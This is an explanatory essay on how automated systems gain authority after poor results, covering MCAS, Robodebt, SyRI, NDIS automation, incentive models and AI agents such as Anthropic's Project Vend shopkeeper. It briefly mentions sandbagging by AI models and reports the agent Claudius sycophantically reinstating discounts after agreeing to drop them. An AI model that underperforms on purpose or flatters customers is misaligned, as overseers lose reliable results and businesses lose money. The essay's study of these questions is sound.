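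The Lion Air crash had other causes besides the expansion. The airline had fitted a badly calibrated sensor the day before, and a separate software error had disabled the alert that the two sensors disagreed. But the original MCAS probably would not have activated on that flight, because it also needed an unusually high G-force, which a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not have produced.

Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the column. Boeing was still redesigning the MAX's version when the second aircraft crashed, more than four months after the first. It later gave the MAX protections similar to the tanker's. According to AirlineRatings, the redesigned MCAS uses both sensors, activates only once after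 incorrect sensor information and has a maximum limit.

### What made the wider authority safer

The insulin trials tested the software doing the job patients would rely on it to do. Some of Boeing's evidence was about a weaker version of MCAS, or one that stopped after three seconds. Testing a system with less authority can miss failures that become dangerous only when it has more, particularly if people then have less time to step in.

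A limit on each action is not enough if the system can keep acting. MCAS was limited to 2.5 degrees per activation, but repeated activations could push the nose down much further than a single one. Virginia's limiter has a stricter limit because, however long it operates, it can only hold the car to the legal speed, with an exception for brief overtaking. A false reading could be dangerous, for example if the device applied a town's speed limit on a motorway, but the driver could still brake and steer.

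An override is useful only if the person knows when to use it and has enough time to do so. The 737 MAX pilots had working override switches, but they had not been trained to recognise MCAS and had only seconds to respond.

An end date for wider authority matters most when evidence of benefit is weak. Virginia doesn't yet know whether its speed-limiter programme prevents crashes, but each driver's limiter comes off after a set period unless the driver fails to complete the programme. Automated insulin delivery has less need for a deadline because trials support it and the sensor keeps showing whether a patient's glucose is under control. MCAS had neither strong evidence nor a deadline, so the more powerful version stayed in service after the first crash until regulators grounded the aircraft.

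## Who gains when results are weak

Nobody has shown that anyone in the cases so far wanted a bad result. But a software company has less reason to prevent a bad year if it expects one to persuade its client to give the software more power. A simple model shows when this matters. The people who check the software's output also have incentives that can make the next result worse.

### When a weak result pays

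Suppose a company supplies the housing office's software and will gain V next year if the office widens the software's authority. Money next year is worth a little less than money now, so the company multiplies V by a discount factor, d, just below 1. A weak result costs it L this year in penalties and lost fees. The company estimates that the office will widen that authority with probability p(low) after a weak result and p(high) after a good one.

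To the company, a good result is worth d × p(high) × V, and a weak one is worth d × p(low) × V − L. It does better with the weak result when

dV[p(low) − p(high)] > L.

Suppose V is £5 million, d is 0.9, L is £1 million, p(low) is 0.6 and p(high) is 0.3. The left side is then £1.35 million, which is £350,000 more than L, so the company gains £350,000 from a weak result. If p(low) were only 0.1, the left side would be minus £900,000, and the company would lose money from a weak result however small L was. With the other figures unchanged, p(low) has to exceed p(high) by about 22 percentage points before the company gains from a weak result.

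The company doesn't have to sabotage anything. Suppose p(low) is 0.4, so the expected gain from expansion is only £450,000 and the company still prefers a good result. But a good result is now worth only £550,000 more to it than a weak one, instead of £1 million. If a repair that would prevent the weak result costs £700,000, the company will skip it, though it would have paid for the repair if results had no effect on the software's authority. To an outsider, this looks like an ordinary budget decision. It is much harder to prove than *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a measurement because a weak result brings a reward. (Some researchers worry that AI models themselves might do this, but here the incentive belongs to the company.)

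The most doubtful assumption is that p(low) is higher than p(high). Participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues trusted a model less after seeing it make mistakes, and a client who reacted the same way would give the company good reason to do well. The assumption is more plausible when software and staff produce the weak result together and managers blame the staff. The company might then gain even from a confusing screen that leads caseworkers to make mistakes.

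### Rescue and reward

Economists have long studied organisations that suffer too little when they fail. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, describes firms that can spend more than they earn because another institution, typically the state, will pay the difference. The help may come as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more confidently a firm expects this help, the softer its budget constraint, and a soft constraint makes the firm less efficient and less responsive to prices.

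In the housing example, a rescue would reduce L. If the company expected the office to waive its losses half the time, L would fall to £500,000, and p(low) would have to exceed p(high) by only 11 points. Even a guaranteed rescue would only reduce L to zero, leaving the company no worse off for failing and able to keep whatever it had saved on repairs. Unlike performance-linked expansion, though, a rescue cannot make failure earn the company new business.

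Expectations matter in both cases. Even if the office has no written rule that rewards weak results, the company may infer one from how the office responded to the last bad audit.

### Vendors, agencies and ministers

A vendor that charges by the case has an interest in wider authority for its system. The claim that vendors respond by neglecting repairs is an inference from the model. To confirm it, an investigator would need a vendor's maintenance records and evidence of what the vendor expected its client to do.

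One disputed American case is evidence that an algorithm's authority expanded, but not of this motive. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to project how long patients would need nursing-home care. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, company documents show that NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, then narrowed this to 1 per cent in 2023. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit argue that the algorithm was wrongly denying coverage. Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth denies using it to decide coverage. If the plaintiffs are right, the algorithm gained authority while its results were poor. But shorter stays save an insurer money, so NaviHealth could have tightened the target for that reason alone.

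For an agency, V may be lower or more predictable spending, and L may be complaints, official inquiries and bad publicity. The Australian aged care department cited weak results when it defended the end of the assessors' override, and it had planned to use the trial data for budget costings. This suggests, but does not show, that the department valued the weak results for their effect on spending. There is no evidence that it let assessments get worse. L also came late, as the Ombudsman's report appeared almost a year after the override ended. By then, the officials who make such a decision may have moved to other jobs.

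Ministers have a different problem, because withdrawing a system they approved would mean admitting a mistake. *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2018) describes a similar problem among officials who supervise failing state-owned companies. Selling a company would force them to acknowledge the loss as their own failure, so they keep it going and "gamble for resurrection". A minister might likewise prefer to give a failing system more power, since he can present this as a repair.

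This analogy only partly fits Australia, because the aged care minister eventually admitted that the assessment system sometimes got things wrong. Ministers in this position don't want a weak result, but if they are reluctant to withdraw a system after one, they raise p(low). A vendor who notices this has less reason to prevent the next weak result.

### The price of disagreeing with the software

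A reviewer usually gains nothing when software gets more authority, but a bad override can have worse consequences for her than accepting an equally bad recommendation.

Employers sometimes penalize workers who depart from an algorithm's output. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of an investigation by the news site STAT, describes NaviHealth employees who had to follow the algorithm's projections almost exactly or risk losing their jobs. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in the lawsuit makes the same allegation. One former case manager told STAT that the company fired her for missing the length-of-stay target and falling behind on paperwork.

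Suppose a case manager has 20 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, and the target applies to her total of 400 days. A 3 per cent margin lets her add 12 days, enough to keep one patient for an extra week, while a 1 per cent margin lets her add only 4. If she follows a projection that is too short, she still meets the target, whatever happens to the patient.

Blame can also come from outside. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge an invented case in which a cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they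 agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The clearest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. When the doctor gave the nonstandard dose, the Americans' average rating was 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had recommended the standard one. When the doctor gave the standard dose, the average was 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. The German physicians also judged the nonstandard dose more favourably when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's advice had no clear effect on their judgment of the standard dose. German laypeople showed the opposite pattern.

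Rejecting the AI's advice did not always bring more blame, though. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally, perhaps because a doctor who accepted it could point to the AI and a doctor who rejected it could point to normal practice. Fear of blame may therefore do little to stop doctors from rejecting unusual advice.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that information and visible effort also affect whether a radiologist is blamed. In one, a radiologist and an AI both missed a brain bleed, and half of the participants sided with the patient. When the researchers told participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong, a third did, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, warns of an "AI penalty"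 for radiologists who miss something the AI found. In a follow-up, the AI flagged a scan as abnormal but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent of jurors found the radiologist at fault if he had looked at the scan once, and 53 per cent if he had looked twice. A second look offers some protection to a doctor who disagrees with the AI, but it takes time.

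These cases were invented, but Albright studied real bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether software rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges had done this in only 32 per cent of such cases just before the law. Lenient decisions then became much more common, although the method for calculating risk stayed the same.

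Albright attributes this to blame, which judges risk mainly when they release someone. Albright told McKay that after the law, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had ignored, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change. Albright estimated that judges had already used the rating in about 80 per cent of cases, and lowered her estimate of the recommendation's effect to allow for the rest. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned almost nothing new from these people's ratings, but lenient decisions in their cases still rose by about 15 percentage points. However, the study did not measure what judges feared, and some may have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

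Paperwork can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a form asks for a reason only when someone overrides the software, agreeing with it is quicker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing too, and making sure that overriding the software does not harm anyone's career.

### Why people stop looking

Losing the last word can reduce effort even if nobody gets blamed. In the model by Athey and colleagues, the worker's favourite option is worth b to him and the AI's choice is worth βb, where β lies between 0 and 1. If he has the last word, anything he finds will count. If the AI has it, his search matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. With b set to 1 and a simple cost of effort, e²/2, he finds his favourite with probability

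e = 1 − βE if he has the last word, and e = 1 − E if the AI has it.

Suppose the AI finds the organisation's best option 60 per cent of the time (E = 0.6), β is 0.5, and the worker's favourite is worth 90 per cent as much to the organisation as the best option, B. With the worker in charge, e is 0.7 and the organisation expects 0.81B. A manager sees that the AI's choices are better for the organisation than the worker's, so she lets the AI make the final decision and expects results to improve. The organisation would get 0.85B if the worker kept trying as hard as before. But e drops to 0.4, and the organisation gets only 0.74B, even though neither the AI nor the worker's ability has changed.

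Effort also falls as the AI improves. If E rises to 0.8, e is 0.6 with the worker in charge and only 0.2 with the AI in charge. Athey and colleagues show that an organisation may therefore sensibly keep its workers alert by choosing a less reliable AI than it could have, or one whose choices they dislike. If the software scores poorly on its own, that doesn't prove anyone neglected it. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), Athey says it can make sense to leave people in charge even when the AI decides better, "because that motivates them to pay attention". Athey and colleagues' results are theoretical, and their paper has no data on how much effort real workers withdraw.

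Athey's worker searches for an option of his own, whereas many reviewers only check what the software has produced. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that job. Their worker can do a task herself, give it to the AI and check the answer, or give it to the AI and not check. A simplified version of their condition for checking is

p × c × G > k,

where p is the software's error rate, c is the share of its errors she would catch, G is what she gains by correcting one, and k is the cost of looking.

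In the housing office, the software gets 20 per cent of awards wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors when they check. If a reviewer values a correction at 8 units of effort and checking an award takes 0.5 units, her expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 8, or 0.8. That is more than the effort required, so she checks. If managers then start questioning every override, and answering them takes 4 units each time, her expected gain drops to 0.4 and she stops checking. She may be just as conscientious as before and know exactly how often the software is wrong.

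In the full model, a worker can also check less thoroughly instead of stopping altogether. But her choice between doing the task herself and giving it to the AI can still change abruptly, so a better AI can produce worse results. In the paper's main example, a worker gets 75 per cent of answers right on her own, and a right answer is worth 14 units more to her than a wrong one. Suppose avoiding the task is worth 1 unit to her and she is no good at spotting the AI's errors. If the AI is right 65 per cent of the time, relying on it would gain her 1 unit but lose her 1.4 through extra mistakes, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70 per cent, she would lose only 0.7 units through extra mistakes, so she hands everything over and the share of right answers falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

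Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to data using the example of one clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got every label right in 17 cases and the AI in 14. With the AI, the clinician got every label right in 15 cases and took about a third less time. Fitted to these figures, the model implies that the clinician put a lot of effort into checking, about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but caught only about 9 per cent of the AI's errors. The drop from 17 cases to 15 could easily be chance, and the researchers don't present the example as a test.

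If every reviewer in the housing office stops checking, the joint error rate rises from 11.6 to 20 per cent, although the software hasn't changed. Managers see a worse result, and their records show that a person approved every wrong award. Removing the reviewers would then save their salaries without adding errors. The argument for removing them was wrong while they were correcting 100 errors in every 1,000 awards, and it holds now because managers made corrections too burdensome for them.

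Paying reviewers for checking could prevent this. In the model by Huang and colleagues, rewarding effort that managers can observe makes more workers check, though the benefit depends on how well they check. Tight deadlines have the opposite effect because they can make careful checking impossible.

### What can outweigh the gain

Many vendors would lose more from a bad year than they could expect to gain. Suppose a weak result also gives the housing company a 10 per cent chance of losing another client worth £5 million. This raises L to £1.5 million, which is more than the £1.35 million the company expects to gain from wider authority. Tougher contract penalties would also raise L, if the office can show that the software was at fault.

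Competition can be even more effective. Suppose the office still widens software's authority after 60 per cent of weak results, but in half of those cases gives the larger job to a rival. The company's own chance of expansion after a weak result is then 30 per cent, the same as after a good one, so it no longer has a reason to welcome a weak result. These pressures are weaker on a public agency, because people who need rent support can't go to another housing office, and on a vendor that the office would find hard to replace.

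Earned autonomy reverses the incentive by making expansion more likely after good results, but it also gives the company a reason to make weak results look good. Suppose p(high) is 0.6 and p(low) is 0.1. A good result then brings the company an expected £2.25 million from wider authority and saves it the £1 million cost of a weak one, so it gains £3.25 million by doing well or appearing to. It could send difficult cases to staff, count awards only after reviewers have corrected them, or record complaints after the audit closes. If improving the software costs £2 million and manipulating the figures costs £200,000, manipulation is cheaper unless the expected penalty for it is more than £1.8 million. The office could then give more authority to a weak system, believing it to be a good one.

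Still, inflated results are easier to catch than neglected repairs. An auditor who draws her own random sample of awards can find that the company's figures are too good. If the company neglected its repairs, the same audit will confirm that the weak result is real. To discover the neglect, she would have to find out which faults the company knew about, what they would have cost to fix and why it didn't fix them.

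## Welfare and fraud systems that missed their targets

Governments often judge benefit systems by financial measures such as overpayments, money recovered and spending growth. In several countries, software gained authority after one of these figures was poor, but not always because of it.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services proposed it, the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and it began as a pilot that year. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the financial year 2010–11.

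The weak result was a backlog of unchecked income mismatches. Tax records suggested that many people had earned more than they had told the department, but staff had time to investigate only a small share of these cases. Previously, officers had responded to a mismatch by looking for better evidence, such as payslips from an employer. Under the new scheme, the person had to explain the mismatch. If they didn't, software could spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculate a debt from the average. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, point out that this moved the burden of proof from the state to the individual.

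Suppose a student works for 10 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,600 in each. She then studies for the other 16, earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. She can earn up to A$300 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings while she was on the benefit. But the software spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been A$350 lower each fortnight, so the software calculates a debt of 16 × A$350, or A$5,600.

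Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If someone receives the benefit all year and earns A$600 every second fortnight without reporting it, she is overpaid by A$150 in each of 13 fortnights. Her average income is A$300 a fortnight, so the software finds no debt.

Averaging works well for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits don't have steady earnings. An expert who examined averaging for the royal commission wrote in Austaxpolicy that it was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up. Averaging was also completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments had developed since the 1980s.

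Later budgets expanded the scheme. Ministers counted on it to save more than A$4 billion, but it eventually cost over A$500 million more to run than it saved. The wish for savings is well documented as a motive. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner described how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". But the expansion alone does not show that disappointing savings caused each extension. Establishing that would require the advice ministers had at the time.

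The savings target also made errors hard to see. A false debt looked like a saving until someone successfully challenged it, so a less accurate method could seem more productive. According to The New Daily (2023), the scheme wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

The public was heavily criticising the scheme by the end of 2016, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts, but the government kept it until November 2019. It then said it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. By then, several oversight agencies had investigated the scheme and a tribunal had rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

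Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, made automated fraud assessments from 2013 to 2015. Redden and colleagues found that it too wrongly accused thousands of people and ran for years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

### SyRI and the law critics called "Super SyRI"

The Dutch government's own fraud software achieved less. From 2014 the social affairs ministry used System Risk Indication, or SyRI, to combine records from different agencies and pick out people who seemed more likely to be committing fraud. Officials decided whether to investigate them, and SyRI could not stop a benefit or create a debt by itself.

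The Dutch system SyRI was meant to find fraud that individual agencies would miss on their own. The Dutch press reported in 2019 that its projects had not uncovered any new fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government then stopped using it. The court's objection did not depend on SyRI's results and would also have applied to a secret system that caught many fraudsters.

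Parliament later passed a broader law on data sharing, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act. Critics called it "Super SyRI" because it lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, pool information about people. The government said the law gave a clear legal basis, with safeguards, to four existing partnerships that work on problems such as organised crime and unexplained wealth.

The law is a doubtful example of weak results leading to more authority for automated systems. The government was already preparing it before the court ruled against SyRI, and had separate reasons for wanting the partnerships to share data. The dates show only that Parliament widened data sharing after an earlier system had disappointed. Pooling data also does not necessarily give software more authority, because that depends on what officials let the software do with the data.

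### American states that must pay for their errors

The US federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of SNAP food benefits, while states decide who qualifies and how much each recipient gets. A 2025 law requires states with high payment error rates to pay part of that cost starting in fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
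|---|---|
| Below 6 per cent | None |
| 6 to below 8 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 8 to below 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 10 per cent or more | 15 per cent |

The national rate for fiscal year 2025, 10.62 per cent, would fall in the highest band.

Under these steps, a state that hands out $2 billion a year in benefits would pay $300 million if its error rate were 10.1 per cent and $200 million if it were 9.9 per cent. Auditors estimate the rate from a sample, so chance alone could decide which amount the state pays.

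The law also lets a state delay the new charge if its error rate is about 13.3 per cent or higher in a qualifying year. A state at 13 per cent could therefore have to pay 15 per cent of its benefits in a year when a state at 14 per cent pays nothing. Congress made the exception because the worst performers need time to improve, but it rewards a state just below the threshold for making more errors.

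None of this gives software any authority. A state can try to reduce errors by hiring and training caseworkers, by buying software that warns them about missing income, or by letting software decide more. Many states could combine these, and a contract for new software does not by itself show that the software makes decisions. Software has authority if caseworkers no longer decide or cannot reject what it proposes.

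The same law raised states' share of administrative costs from 50 to 75 per cent this October, so a caseworker who costs $80,000 a year now costs the state $60,000 instead of $40,000. But a state that saved $100 million by dropping one band could pay for over 1,600 such caseworkers, so the penalty itself encourages states to choose whatever they believe will reduce measured errors fastest, whether that is software or staff.

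The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, and auditors track wrongful refusals separately. A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing doubtful applicants, some of whom qualify. Software that strictly refused these applicants would look more accurate by the rate that determines the state's bill.

### Computers and "evaluative determinations" in disability support

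Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. It has 775,000 participants, compared with initial estimates of about 410,000, according to Head Topics' *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws*. In January 2026 federal, state and territory leaders agreed to cut its annual cost growth to 5 to 6 per cent or lower. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) names unforeseen growth and fraud as the two main problems a new bill would address.

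The bill also let computer programs make "evaluative determinations". The department defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets a requirement.

The same bill responds to overspending on the NDIS and expands automation, but the department gives other reasons for the automation. The agency that runs the NDIS processes over 660,000 claims a day, which its staff could not do by hand, and the department expects automation to make decisions quicker and more consistent. These reasons would apply even if costs were on target. The bill documents a link between overspending and the reforms as a whole, but the link to automation is much weaker.

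The agency was already using computers to help process many of these claims. For that work, the bill mainly gave software formal authority to do what it was already doing, but it could also allow software to do much more.

The bill allowed automation under three existing sections of the law and a new section on maximum prices. One of the existing sections covers what goes into a participant's plan, where software would sort supports into groups. The other two cover payments and claims. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament may strike down. Before a program takes over any decision, the agency's chief executive must authorise it in writing. If the decision involves an evaluative determination, the chief executive must also issue rules for the program to follow.

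The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains these rules as a decision tree. The answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, always no if E, F, G or H is present, and left to a person in every other case. Under such rules, a program might approve a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

On the department's account, then, the program never really exercises discretion. The chief executive decides in advance how to use it in simple cases, and people handle the difficult ones. This is reasonable if the rules can be used to identify the difficult cases. But a participant may have an unusual reason for an exception that nobody thought to include in the rules. If her case also fits one of the listed circumstances, the program will decide it without sending it to a person.

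Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) raised this objection in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They believe no earlier Australian law had explicitly allowed the automation of discretionary decisions. They argue that a computer can check whether someone is on a list of citizens, but judging whether she is at risk of poverty requires attention to her circumstances. They would generally ban automated discretion unless it clearly benefits the person affected. The equipment example would pass that test, since it ends in approval. They complained that every example in the original memorandum was a refusal, so the revised version at least answers that complaint.

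Their second concern was the minister's power to add sections, which could in theory extend automation to the entire scheme. The department says it listed only provisions for which it understood the whole process, and left out others because the systems were not ready. It is considering age and residency checks next. Brennan and colleagues reply that Parliament cannot judge whether a decision is suitable for automation until someone has shown that the system works.

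The override is also narrow. The chief executive can replace a program's decision that is wrong or not the preferable one, and can backdate the correction, but cannot delegate this power to staff. Even if only one claim in 10,000 needed correcting, 660,000 claims a day would leave the chief executive with 66 corrections to make daily. According to Brennan and colleagues, the bill did not oblige the chief executive to consider every request. People keep any right of review they would have had against a human's decision, but not every decision carries one.

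People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) called for a complete ban on automated decisions. The government instead agreed to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Senate later passed the bill with 63 amendments, but none that independents or advocates had wanted, according to abilityNEWS's *The Week that Was* (2026).

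Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the governor-general signed it the next day, according to NDIS (2026). It is now Act No. 66 of 2026. Under the timetable in the memorandum, the automation powers took effect a week after the signature.

It is too early to know how well they work. The agency's annual report must include some information about decisions that the chief executive rejected or replaced, but a low number could mean either that the programs rarely err or that few complaints reach the chief executive. The law also requires an independent review, starting in October 2027 according to the department's memorandum but in 2029 according to its July fact sheet. The review must cover participants' outcomes and appeal rights, but the required topics do not specifically include the accuracy of automated decisions.

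A separate plan could reduce human discretion without using the new power. Guardian Australia reported in 2025 that a computer program would generate participants' support plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. Brennan and colleagues say an assessor who disagreed could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs, much as in aged care. An agency spokesperson said the tool was not an automated system because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. This did not address the critics' concern about who could change the result.

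The department did not list the planning sections for automation, and says it has not yet decided what role computers will play in them. It also says that software generally needs no special authorisation if it only helps a person decide. But if the person must accept the software's plan, the software controls the decision.

### Sixty-one systems that governments stopped or banned

Governments do withdraw automated systems, sometimes before the systems have done much harm. Redden and colleagues found 61 systems that public bodies had cancelled, paused or banned in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked researchers and campaigners for cases and searched the press, government documents and organisations' websites, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 cases in more detail and interviewed 23 people.

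The most common reason was that officials doubted a system was effective, which played a part in 31 of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical press investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. Concerns inside government about privacy, fairness or discrimination played a part in 13, and critical official reviews in 12. Most cases had more than one reason.

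That is good evidence that poor performance can lead to a system losing its authority. But like *The Fall of an Algorithm*, the study covers only systems that someone had stopped, so it cannot show how often this happens. Sixty-one cancellations would be about 30 per cent of 200 systems with weak results, but about 3 per cent of 2,000. Nobody knows how many such systems governments ran, since most governments did not publish a list of the systems they used.

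Not all of the 61 cases involved a system that had performed badly. Redden and colleagues classed 18 as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, though some police forces may already have tried it. Three other systems ended during development, nine after a pilot and 31 after officials had put them into use. The search also favoured cases that attracted attention, so it could easily miss an agency that quietly let a contract expire, and it may exaggerate how often protest and the press contribute to cancellations.

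A later example is Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on unemployment benefits who don't meet requirements such as looking for work. Their payments can be suspended or cancelled automatically. The government paused the cancellations in July 2024 after discovering legal problems. Brennan and colleagues report that in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department's cancellations of income support had been unlawful. The title of the Ombudsman's report gives the cause as "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

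This was a direct response to a fault in automated decisions, and it reduced the software's authority. The government was still dealing with the consequences two years later, when its 2026 budget listed the framework as an "unquantifiable liability".

### What separates cancellation from expansion

The cases differ partly in what the bad figures measure. Rising NDIS costs and uninvestigated income mismatches existed before software got its new powers, so officials could offer software as a solution. The problem with the benefit cancellations lay in the automated decisions themselves, which made it harder to argue that the system should have more control. But software can stay in use even when it is known to be at fault. Robodebt continued for almost three years after its errors had become a public controversy.

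Legal findings seem to matter because they remove some of an agency's excuses. An agency with a high error rate can claim that more data or fewer human changes would improve the system, but it can't make unlawful decisions lawful by producing more of them. Officials cancelled 31 systems in Redden and colleagues' sample after putting them into use, 18 of them because of a government review or a legal challenge. But a government can change the law, so losing in court does not always reduce what software may do in the long run.

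An agency's incentives also depend on who bears the losses from its mistakes, and when. Robodebt's false debts brought in money at first, while the people who received the letters had to disprove the debts. The government bore the full financial cost only after those people had organised and gone to court. Under the incentive model, a loss that comes years later discourages an agency less than one in the same budget.

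An automated system is easier to abandon before an agency depends on it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, predictive policing software it was trying out. Their review informed the state's decision not to continue, and its police could still use their ordinary methods. An agency that has dismissed its experienced staff would first have to recruit and train replacements, so another software upgrade looks cheaper.

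These explanations fit the cases, but the cases are few and mostly well known. A proper test would start with a list of automated systems and their results, then track what each agency did next, including the agencies that did nothing.

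## AI agents after poor results

Governments usually need a new law, rule or contract to give an automated system more authority. The user of an AI agent can often do it by changing a setting, perhaps a minute after the agent has failed at a task.

### How people set an agent's authority

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model can write an email by itself, but it can send one only if someone gives it an email tool. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine which accounts and records the tools can reach. A budget limits how much the agent may spend or how long it may run. An approval prompt makes the agent ask a person before it acts.

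Suppose a programmer gives an agent a tool for running commands on a company's computers. The agent needs the database password to delete customer records, and even with the password, an approval prompt may stop it. If the programmer then turns off the prompts, the agent has more authority even though it has no new tools.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of every action by default, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's research. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of these requests. Nearly all of the requests may be harmless, or many users may have stopped reading them. If they have, the agent has real authority over most actions, though the user keeps the formal right to refuse.

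Some new tools barely change an agent's authority, such as one that shows a shopkeeping agent what its stock cost so that it can set better prices. A payment card expands the agent's authority by letting it spend money without asking.

### Missing access or poor judgment

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent why a website is slow, and the agent gives the wrong answer. It may have lacked permission to read server records it needed, or it may have had all the information it needed and misunderstood it. The wrong answer looks the same either way. The programmer can grant permission in seconds but can't do much about the model's judgment, so wider access is a tempting first response even when lack of access wasn't the problem.

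Granting more access may also seem to help when it had no effect. An agent's performance varies between attempts at the same task. If this agent finds the fault in 60 per cent of attempts, with or without the server records, it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding after a failure. A programmer who grants access after a failure and then sees the agent succeed will probably conclude that it needed the access. This is regression to the mean, as in the housing office example, but with a single task.

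The programmer could test whether the agent needs the records by running the task 20 times with them and 20 times without, on a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. If the agent succeeds 12 times without the records and 13 times with them, access made little difference. If it succeeds 19 times with them, lack of access was probably the problem. Granting wider access without such a test can make poor judgment more dangerous, because an agent that misunderstands a database does more harm if it can also change it.

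### Project Vend's first phase

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could email only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop and played the part of its wholesaler.

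The shop lost money. Its value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become popular with the staff, and sold them at a loss. Claudius also gave away stock and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

Anthropic thought many of these mistakes very likely happened because the model needed more "scaffolding", meaning more careful prompts and easier tools. This explains some of the mistakes better than others. Claudius had no proper system for keeping track of customers, so a better one might have helped. But it priced the cubes without doing any research, even though it could already search the web. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued to do so after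 a customer pointed this out.

Claudius's discounts are even harder to blame on missing access. An employee questioned a 25 per cent staff discount when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to say yes, and a new tool alone can't solve that.

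### More tools and a chief executive

Anthropic and Andon Labs then replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). They gave Claudius customer records, a web browser, the purchase cost of each item and a way to collect payment before ordering. They did not let it pay for anything, so that it would always check with a person before buying.

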